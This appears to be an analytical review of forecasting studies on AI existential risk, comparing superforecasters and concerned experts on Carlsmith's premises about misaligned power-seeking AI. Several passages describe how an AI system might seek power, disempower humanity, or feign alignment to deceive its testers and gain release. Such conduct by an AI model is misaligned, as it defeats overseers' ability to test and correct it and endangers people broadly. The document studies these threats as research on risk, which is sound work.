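# Whether breaking the case for AI risk into premises brought skeptical and concerned forecasters closer

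## The gap between superforecasters and AI risk experts

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity this century differ widely, even among people who have spent months on the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. A year later the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited eleven people who worried about AI and eleven skeptics, and asked them about a slightly broader outcome. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group started from a median of 25% and the skeptical group from 0.1%.

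The tournament gap is about eightfold. The 2023 gap is 250-fold, mainly because the organisers sought skeptics who had forecast under 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to forecast over 10%.

Researchers in several projects have tried to explain the disagreement by splitting the question of AI risk into smaller ones. They hoped to find specific points on which the two sides disagreed, and perhaps to bring them closer together, but a project can achieve one of these aims without the other.

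### Terms

Superforecasters are the people who did best in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ordinary people forecast world events. The questions were the kind that resolve in a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The year 2100 is much further away, and nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' skill carries over to forecasts that long.

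"Existential catastrophe" has no settled definition. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the 2023 study, it covered human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament instead estimated the chances of "catastrophe", meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction", meaning a population under 5,000. Humanity could recover fully from a catastrophe in the tournament's sense, so forecasts of it are not directly comparable to forecasts of existential catastrophe.

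Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, in ways that could bring it into conflict with people. (Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to do harm presents a different problem, misuse.)

Decomposition means replacing one probability estimate with estimates of the steps, indicators or conditions it depends on. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the final outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term more narrowly than usual, because they weight the size of the change by how likely each answer is. They treat an event as a "red flag" and a poor crux if it would alarm everyone but almost no one expects it.

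In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree on a procedure and state in advance what evidence would change their views. Usually each side must also show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and sometimes an umpire checks this.

### The 2022 tournament

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for money to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates, among them a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within about a century. Many people cited the table, though it gave only one man's opinion. Karger said in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of existential risks, and that definitions of AI risk in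 the existing literature ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI killing everyone. The team spent about six months writing definitions before asking anyone for an estimate.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams. The experts came from fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They included published machine-learning researchers, graduate students and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. About 30 of them answered the AI questions as specialists.

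Participants worked through four stages. They first forecast alone. Then superforecasters and experts joined separate teams and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

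To encourage good arguments, the organisers paid cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because participants couldn't wait until 2100 for a prize and nobody would be alive to pay one after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

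Forecasts for questions beyond 2030 were judged by reciprocal scoring. A forecaster gives an estimate and also predicts what the other superforecasters and the other experts will say. The most accurate predictions of those groups' answers get the best score. The method is based on the assumption that someone who can predict careful people's judgments is probably a careful judge too. There is some evidence for this on short-range questions but none yet on long-range ones.

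Within both groups, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, which is below the median for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. They did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Knowing each other's opinions is a different skill from predicting the future, so high reciprocal scores are limited evidence that the low estimates are right.

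### What the two groups forecast

Hadshar gives the final medians for AI at three dates. The ratios in the last column are simple division.

| AI causes, by this date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe, 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe, 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction, 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
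| Extinction, 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

At longer horizons, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts is smaller but the difference in percentage points is larger, so whether they disagree more about 2030 or about 2100 depends on the measure. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice of measure should depend on how the forecasts will be used. If someone multiplies each group's probability by the harm a disaster would do, the results will differ by the same ratio as the probabilities. Someone who wants to keep the risk under a fixed limit, say 5%, needs to look at the probabilities themselves. The 200-fold ratio for 2030 should be given little weight, because researchers know very little about whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-five-thousand risk. If no disaster happens by 2030, that outcome will be consistent with both groups' forecasts.

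Experts did not give higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%, and that risk has a usable historical record. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, nuclear experts estimated 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI, but the gap in percentage points was about six times wider for AI. Both groups also rated AI as the largest single source of extinction risk.

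The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Although the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share.

The tournament would have understated the gap between superforecasters and AI risk experts if many people with the strongest views declined to take part. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on the problem than spend 50 hours forecasting it. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were plainly mistaken and the exercise would not be fun.

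### Months of argument, little movement

The organisers expected discussion to bring the forecasts closer together, according to Morris, who wrote with the institute about its next steps. Morris reports that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. In the peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. In May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already in public use, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly did not.

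This finding covers only the long-run questions. Too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the short-run questions to measure convergence there, which Karger called a flaw of the project.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the original report, called the failure to converge the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised. If two people with different evidence share it honestly and reason well, each should treat the other's estimate as information, and their estimates should move closer together. The participants also had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

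The gap may have persisted partly because the discussions never went deep enough. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closer. His one clear success was with a person who doubted that a machine could ever understand causality. McCluskey sent him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. The person became less doubtful, though McCluskey guessed that he had other doubts that never came up. The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes this account in Astral Codex Ten's *The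 Extinction Tournament*, concluded that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, was too short for even a clever newcomer to absorb the argument about AI.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. The stalemate would be odd among ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but it is less odd among ordinary people, who look for evidence that they were right and do so more freely when they won't live to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit motivated reasoning. The forecasts also fit a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late and suddenly, so they don't settle the matter, though such a belief makes it harder to explain why these forecasters misjudged other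 people's opinions.

### Agreement about the near future

Although experts thought extinction was eight times as likely as superforecasters did, they expected only somewhat faster progress in AI. Superforecasters expected an AI system to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. For an advanced AI system with a long list of specified abilities, the medians were 2060 and 2046. For AI as the main author of three *New York Times* bestsellers, they were 2050 and 2038. The groups' forecasts of AI performance on three standard tests in 2030 differed little or not at all. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, regardless of whether they were experts or superforecasters, and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed.

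Morris explains why this makes events less likely to settle the argument. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an event probability *p* and a skeptic gives it probability *q*. If the event happens, an onlooker who is unsure which of them understands AI better should multiply the odds in favour of the worried forecaster by *p/q*. If *p* and *q* are equal, that factor is 1, and the onlooker has learned nothing about whom to believe.

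Two forecasters may both give a 20% chance to some alarming AI capability and still draw quite different conclusions if it appears. Learning whether they would differ means asking each for a conditional forecast of what would happen by 2100 if the capability appeared. The tournament did not include such questions about AI extinction.

A later survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or to change the world about as much. On that assumption, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, but the difference grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. If the two sides had disagreed mainly about whether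 AGI was coming, assuming its arrival should have removed most of the gap.

But part of the increase may come from the wording of the survey question. As Hadshar quotes it, the question asked for the probability of human extinction without naming AI as the cause. The figures of 1% and 6% match what superforecasters and experts (from all fields together) gave in the tournament for extinction from any cause.

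The groups did disagree sharply about the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. When both groups were asked to assume such growth by 2070, the experts' median forecast for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%, which is closer together than under the AGI assumption. With 23 experts and the same loose wording, this is only weak evidence that the two sides may start to disagree over how AI's capabilities would affect the world.

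### Ways to split the question

The teams had already begun to break the argument into parts in their written explanations. Hadshar sorts what they wrote under six questions: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have a practical way to kill everyone, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would hand it power. Skeptics doubted that AI could kill everyone because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. Concerned forecasters listed engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and added that an attack needs to succeed only once. Skeptics also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while concerned forecasters expected people to give it power because doing so would be more efficient.

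Other projects, some of them older than the tournament, have used more formal kinds of decomposition:

- A premise chain lists steps that must all occur for the catastrophe to happen, asks for the probability of each on condition that the earlier steps hold, and multiplies the answers, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did with his premises about power-seeking AI.
- Near-term indicator questions ask about events that will resolve within a few years, and about how each result would change the forecast for 2100.
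- A tree of conditional forecasts arranges such questions in branches, so that a forecaster gives a probability at every fork and an estimate of the final outcome at the end of every path.

Alexander's review of the tournament contains a small premise chain. Human-level AI arrives by 2100 (*A*); it is misaligned and wants to kill all humans (*M*); it succeeds (*K*). Then

P(extinction) = P(*A*) × P(*M* given *A*) × P(*K* given *A* and *M*).

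An early AI system could be misaligned but far too weak to hurt anybody. Restricting *M* to the first AI system able to kill everyone avoids this problem, but it makes *K* certain by definition and moves all the doubt into *M*. Two people can compare their steps only if they have divided the argument the same way.

Even dividing the argument cleanly into premises may not reveal one main source of disagreement. The eightfold gap of 2022 could come from one of three steps, with experts and superforecasters differing by a factor of eight on that step and agreeing on the other two. It could equally come from a factor of two at each step, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, in which case there is no single disagreement to investigate.

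### Locating a disagreement and reducing it

Breaking the case for AI risk into premises could help in three ways. It could show at which step or on which condition forecasters' estimates differ. It could lead forecasters to change their overall estimates if these no longer fit after they work through the parts. It could also close the gap between the two groups.

Two people can discover exactly where they differ and still disagree. They can also both change their minds without getting closer. If the experts in 2022 had halved their 3% forecast and the superforecasters their 0.38%, the difference in percentage points would have halved, but the experts' forecast would still have been about eight times the superforecasters'. A gap can also close because of something in the news, even if the decomposition had no effect.

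The 2022 tournament recorded forecasts before and after participants argued, so it could test whether discussion changed minds and closed the gap, but it did not ask participants to build their estimates from separate premises. In the exercise on Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters estimated the probability of the steps in his argument. Their estimates could show where people disagreed, and could reveal a change of mind in anyone who had given an overall estimate beforehand. But the exercise did not pair superforecasters with concerned experts, so it could not test whether working through the steps together brings the two sides closer.

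The 2023 adversarial collaboration paired skeptical and concerned forecasters, so it could test all three benefits, but only for near-term indicators and not for a chain of premises. The institute's separate project on conditional trees developed a method for generating informative questions, which helps locate a disagreement rather than close it. Many of the tournament's short-run questions have now come due, and the results could in principle change minds. They have given neither group much reason to defer to the other, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts forecasting in their own fields.

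No known study has taken concerned experts and superforecasters together through one agreed chain of premises and recorded their forecasts before and after.

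## Estimating the argument premise by premise

Superforecasters and people more worried about AI have separately assigned probabilities to the same chain of premises. Carlsmith (2021) set out the chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on existential risk. Open Philanthropy asked a range of readers to review the draft and estimate the probability of each premise. It later paid Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, to ask 21 of them the same questions.

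### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

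1. Timelines, 65%: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after release than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to release.
4. High-impact failures, 65%: some released systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
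5. Disempowerment, 40%: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe, roughly in Ord's sense.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't change his figures for the six premises, so a premise-by-premise comparison has to use the 2021 numbers. An online *Summary* of a later, shorter version of the argument, which has three events instead of six premises, also gives his estimate as more than 10%.

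He warned readers not to put much confidence in any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The third premise concerns misalignment, and Carlsmith found parts of it hard to think about. He worried mainly about how developers currently build AI systems. They search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour, and they neither directly control nor understand the objectives it ends up with. But he thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Developers can also limit what a system can do and what situations it encounters.

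The premise also depends on whether a dangerous system would look safe enough to release. A system might pretend to be better aligned than it is if it cares about being released, but this would work only if nobody caught it. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many of the problems unless the system successfully deceived its testers. He added that companies might still release a system they had doubts about because it was very profitable, because they overestimated their control over it, or because a competitor was about to release one.

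### What the superforecasters and reviewers estimated

Good Judgment classed ten of its 21 superforecasters as AI experts and the rest as non-experts. In September 2022 they read the report and made their estimates alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where superforecasters could work as a team and challenge one another. Others also added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

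The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had approached directly included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Twelve of them allowed it to publish their answers. For each premise, the reviewer median in this table is based on ten to twelve of those people's answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, median | Superforecasters, Sept 2022, median | Superforecasters, Sept 2022, range | Superforecasters, May 2023, median |
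|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 5–91.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 20–100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 5–100% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 0.001–100% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 0–70% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 0.1–100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | about 3% | 0.3% | 0–15% | 1% |

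The superforecasters' medians are higher than Carlsmith's on each of the first three premises: that APS systems would be possible, that people would want to build them, and that aligning them would be much harder than building attractive misaligned ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. This is 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters' final medians, a small difference. The estimates diverge when the later premises are included.

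The superforecasters disagreed a lot with each other, which the medians don't show. Five of the 21 gave a total of 5% or more, while three gave a total below one in a million. Another answered "20% or around 0%", which the range in the table leaves out. On high-impact failures, one superforecaster gave 0.001% and another gave 100%.

The reviewers' estimates varied even more. David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave a total probability of 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, gave more than 77%. So the reviewers as a group don't represent the concerned side.

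Their comments on alignment difficulty are more useful than their median. Ben Garfinkel, who gave the premise 15%, thought it might well be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. David Wallace gave it 30% because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding a good deal about their goals. In that case, progress in capabilities would also bring progress in alignment.

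Thorstad, whose estimate was 0.1%, wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would all seek resources and self-preservation. His later paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that others have offered in support of the hypothesis.

At the other end, Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* put a version of the premise at 95%. Soares pointed out that humans invented condoms even though evolution had selected them very strongly for reproduction, and he found it blindly optimistic to expect developers to do better in a hurry. Carlsmith replied that developers, unlike evolution, will be watching for this kind of divergence and trying to prevent it.

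The superforecasters' estimates did not change Carlsmith's mind much, though he became somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning. He wrote that their written arguments had not persuaded him much and that he was unsure how much to defer to numbers alone on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower.

### Which premises account for the gap

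Suppose two people fill in the same chain and reach totals *P* and *Q*. The ratio of their totals is the product of the ratios at each premise:

*P/Q* = (*p*₁/*q*₁) × (*p*₂/*q*₂) × … × (*p*ₙ/*q*ₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so premise *i* accounts for this share of the gap:

ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) / ln(*P/Q*)

The shares add up to 100%. A premise on which the two people agree gets zero. A share is negative if the person with the lower overall probability gave that premise the higher probability, because their disagreement there narrows the overall gap.

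Multiplying the superforecasters' final medians for the premises gives 0.21%, about 1/25 of the result from Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate divided by the superforecasters' | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8.0 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4 | 27% |

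Disempowerment accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and alignment difficulty has a negative share. The September 2022 medians give much the same ranking, with 62% for disempowerment, 44% for high-impact failures, 12% for catastrophe and −13% for alignment difficulty.

The fourth and fifth premises together account for 95% of the gap using the final medians and 106% using the earlier ones. This combined figure is more trustworthy than either premise's share, because the same belief can lower either estimate. Someone who expects people to learn from early accidents could doubt that the damage will reach a trillion dollars (the fourth premise) or doubt that it will go much further once it has (the fifth). An anonymous reviewer who was optimistic about such warnings gave high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 90%, while the superforecasters gave 25% and 5%. Neel Nanda, another reviewer,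 suggested making warning shots (failures serious enough to alert people but not to ruin them) a separate variable.

The crux may be whether people could contain AI systems that had started to seek power. Carlsmith thought they might. A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of all human power, and he noted that accidents had led countries to cut back on nuclear energy. Soares doubted that there would be many chances to learn, because he thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also doubted that people would use such a chance, since he thought a pandemic costing ten trillion dollars had not led governments to stop dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he could easily imagine international bans if an AI system killed 50 million people while trying to kill everyone.

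The sixth premise, that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take permanent control, differs from the others because it depends partly on what is worth wanting, as well as on what the systems would do with the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave it 50%, thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human ones. Carlsmith considers the premise largely a matter of ethics, so he was even less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If you leave this premise out and compare the chances of disempowerment, the factor of 25 falls to about ten. Much of the apparent disagreement about risk may therefore be about values, or about what the premise means.

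### Why the medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' final medians for the premises multiply to 0.21%, but the median of the totals they gave was 1%. In September 2022, the product was higher than the median total, at 0.89% compared with 0.3%. Between the two rounds, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk therefore fell to about a quarter of its earlier value if measured by the product, but roughly tripled if measured by the median total.

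The median total can differ from the product of the medians for each premise, even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. For example, one person might give two premises 90% and 10%, a second 10% and 90%, and a third 50% and 50%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 50%, and those medians multiply to 25%. This happens because the third person is in the middle on both premises but has the highest total.

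Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for an overall probability as well as probabilities for the six premises, and some gave a total far from the product of their six answers. The table of shares therefore describes a hypothetical superforecaster who holds the median view on every premise. It breaks down a 25-fold gap between Carlsmith and this forecaster, but the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' median total was only fivefold.

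Comparing two real people whose answers do multiply to their totals avoids the problem. For example, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, had a total of 30%, far above Carlsmith's, while one of the superforecasters had a total of 0.2%. Their largest difference by far was on disempowerment, which Lifland put at 80% and the superforecaster at 4%. It accounts for 62% of their gap. For another superforecaster, whose total was 0.5%, disempowerment accounts for 34% of the gap with Lifland, timelines for 29%, high-impact failures for 23% and alignment difficulty for 15%. The two superforecasters reached similar totals for different reasons, so a discussion that might have changed one's mind could have been irrelevant to the other.

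Alignment difficulty can still be important, depending on whom you compare. Soares gave quick answers to all six premises (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%), which multiply to 69%. Between him and Carlsmith, alignment difficulty accounts for 31% of the gap and disempowerment for 33%. People who already take the risk seriously may argue mostly about whether alignment is hard, while superforecasters accept that it may be hard and doubt the premises that follow.

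Comparing these forecasts assumes that everyone was answering the same question. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the survey form for the reviewers, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims". Garfinkel and Thorstad both wanted to know more exactly what counted as planning. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things (the table uses their average). The forecasters may also have had different technologies in mind. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. An APS system has to beat humans only at some powerful tasks, but Carlsmith wondered whether this difference in definition was enough to justify so large a gap.

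### Splitting the misalignment premise

Even if everyone means the same thing by a premise, a difference in their estimates of it may reflect several disagreements. Suppose, hypothetically, that a concerned forecaster gives the misalignment premise 40% and a skeptic gives it 4%. This tenfold difference on one question appears to be their crux.

Now split the premise into three sub-steps. The AI system has long-term goals at all; those goals conflict with what its developers intended; and testing fails to reveal the conflict before release. If each forecaster is equally confident of all three, their answers are the cube roots of their original estimates:

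- concerned forecaster: 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.40
- skeptic: 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.04

The tenfold gap has become three gaps, each a factor of about 2.2 and each accounting for exactly a third of the total. No single crux stands out. A skeptic who comes to agree completely about long-term goals would move from 4% to about 9%, still less than a quarter of the other forecaster's estimate. (The smaller gaps are moderate only as ratios. In percentage points, 74% and 34% are slightly further apart than 40% and 4%.)

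The effect gets stronger with more sub-steps. If the premise had six equal parts, the two forecasters would give about 86% and 58% on each part. Those estimates differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so the forecasters could roughly agree on each part and still differ by a factor of ten on the conclusion.

The whole disagreement could instead come from one sub-step. If the concerned forecaster gives 80%, 80% and 62.5% and the skeptic gives 8%, 80% and 62.5%, the totals are still 40% and 4%, but the two differ only about whether AI systems will have long-term goals. Researchers could distinguish this case from the one with three equal gaps only by asking forecasters about each sub-step.

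Splitting a premise can also reveal disagreements that the overall estimate hides. One person might give the three sub-steps 50%, 100% and 80%, and another 100%, 50% and 80%, and both would put the premise at 40%. The same could be true of Carlsmith and the superforecasters, whose estimates for alignment difficulty look fairly close. Carlsmith's account of that premise has at least two parts, how hard it is to make a system safe and how easily an unsafe one would pass for safe. The superforecasters may have been more pessimistic than he was about one and less pessimistic about the other.

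No known study has asked superforecasters and concerned experts to estimate sub-steps like these. Such a study could start from existing lists. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had suitable participants for such a study, but it kept to near-term indicators. Nine of its eleven skeptics were superforecasters, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

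### Whether a chain favours low estimates

Soares's main objection to the report's method was that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give an answer that is much too low, an error some writers call the multiple-stage fallacy. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step something like 50%. With *n* steps, the total then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject is. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Soares observed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and suspected that it came mostly from the format.

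Part of the argument is about conditional probability. To estimate the fifth premise properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first four have come true, which would be quite unlike the world most people expect. Whatever made the first four true, perhaps very fast progress or incompetent governments, would probably make the fifth more likely too. Later estimates in the chain should therefore often be close to 100%, and Soares thinks most people are reluctant to go that high. His own answers, for example, came to 77% with three premises but only 69% with six, and he thought both figures were too low.

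Soares also objected to making catastrophe, rather than survival, the outcome that requires every condition to hold. In Carlsmith's chain, six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares suggested a chain in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he made up for illustration and said weren't his own estimates, yields a 22.5% chance of survival. Estimates that sound cautious can therefore produce a very low or a very high risk, depending on which chain is used.

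Lifland made a related criticism. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will cause a disaster, and Lifland thought this makes it easy to forget how many developers there might be and that all of them have to be kept from releasing an AI system that disempowers humanity. He compared the problem to a board game in which a good player looks for positions that are nearly sure to win instead of only trying not to lose. The safe position here is one where nobody anywhere is going to release such a system. If that position is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the later premises may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

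Carlsmith anticipated some of these criticisms and agreed that forecasters may fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true, that extra premises may lower the total estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes his total a lower bound. But he didn't think the missing scenarios accounted for most of the risk. He also thought it was wrong to treat every multi-step argument as a trick. For example, breaking down the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you correctly shows why it is tiny. In the forum thread on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

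To check his answer, Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, so halving the number of premises didn't raise his total, though Soares's rule of thumb would predict that it should. This is weak evidence, because he already knew what total he believed and, as he admitted, had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

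Carlsmith replied that Soares's chain for survival assumes humanity needs all three conditions, and that this is far from certain. For example, people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than twenty years, or without being especially competent. Lifland's approach seemed too broad to him, since reaching a good future also requires avoiding deliberate misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that the unrelated disasters were outside the report's scope but still wanted forecasters to ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

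Good Judgment asked its superforecasters directly whether their multiplied total differed from the probability they would have given without the steps. Most of their totals match the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding, so they probably multiplied, and we can't tell from the totals what they would have said otherwise. A few people gave totals that differed from the product, usually higher ones. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but the total given was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, and that person gave 5%. Among the earlier reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a total of 65%, while his answers multiply to 44%. One superforecaster gave a lower total, 12% instead of 16%. Soares would expect totals to be higher than the product, but these cases are too few to prove much.

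Another question from the same project skips most of the steps. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their total for the chain was 1%, or about 1.25% assuming that APS systems are possible by 2070. The estimate without the chain is nearly five times higher, which is again what Soares would expect. However, that question allows another 130 years for the disaster to happen and sets a higher bar for what counts as the relevant AI, and either could explain the difference.

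The size of the bias therefore remains unknown. Some of the most worried people also didn't accept the chain as a fair description of the problem, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone trying to locate the disagreement. Soares mostly worked with the three-premise version and replaced the APS system with his own idea of a dangerous AI. Lifland answered all six questions but thought their framing biased the result. Both sides can use the log-ratio calculation to rank the premises of a chain they have filled in, but not to decide whether they should have used a different chain.

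If the superforecasters had worked through Soares's chain for survival, their main difference from him might have appeared somewhere else. They gave only a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, so they would presumably expect humanity to get the twenty years that his first condition requires. No known study has asked them about the other two conditions.

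## What eight weeks of structured exchange changed

Several readers of the 2022 tournament's results blamed its design for the forecasters' failure to converge. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that many participants had met the argument for AI extinction before, including the "AI experts", some of whom might just make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the experts might not do much better than random guessing. He had also come unprepared himself, because after so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent advances were hype. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that team members seemed to comment and chat less as the tournament went on. Rosenberg and colleagues, who collect these complaints, add an opposing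 one from readers who suspected that the experts spent too much time talking to people who shared their worldview.

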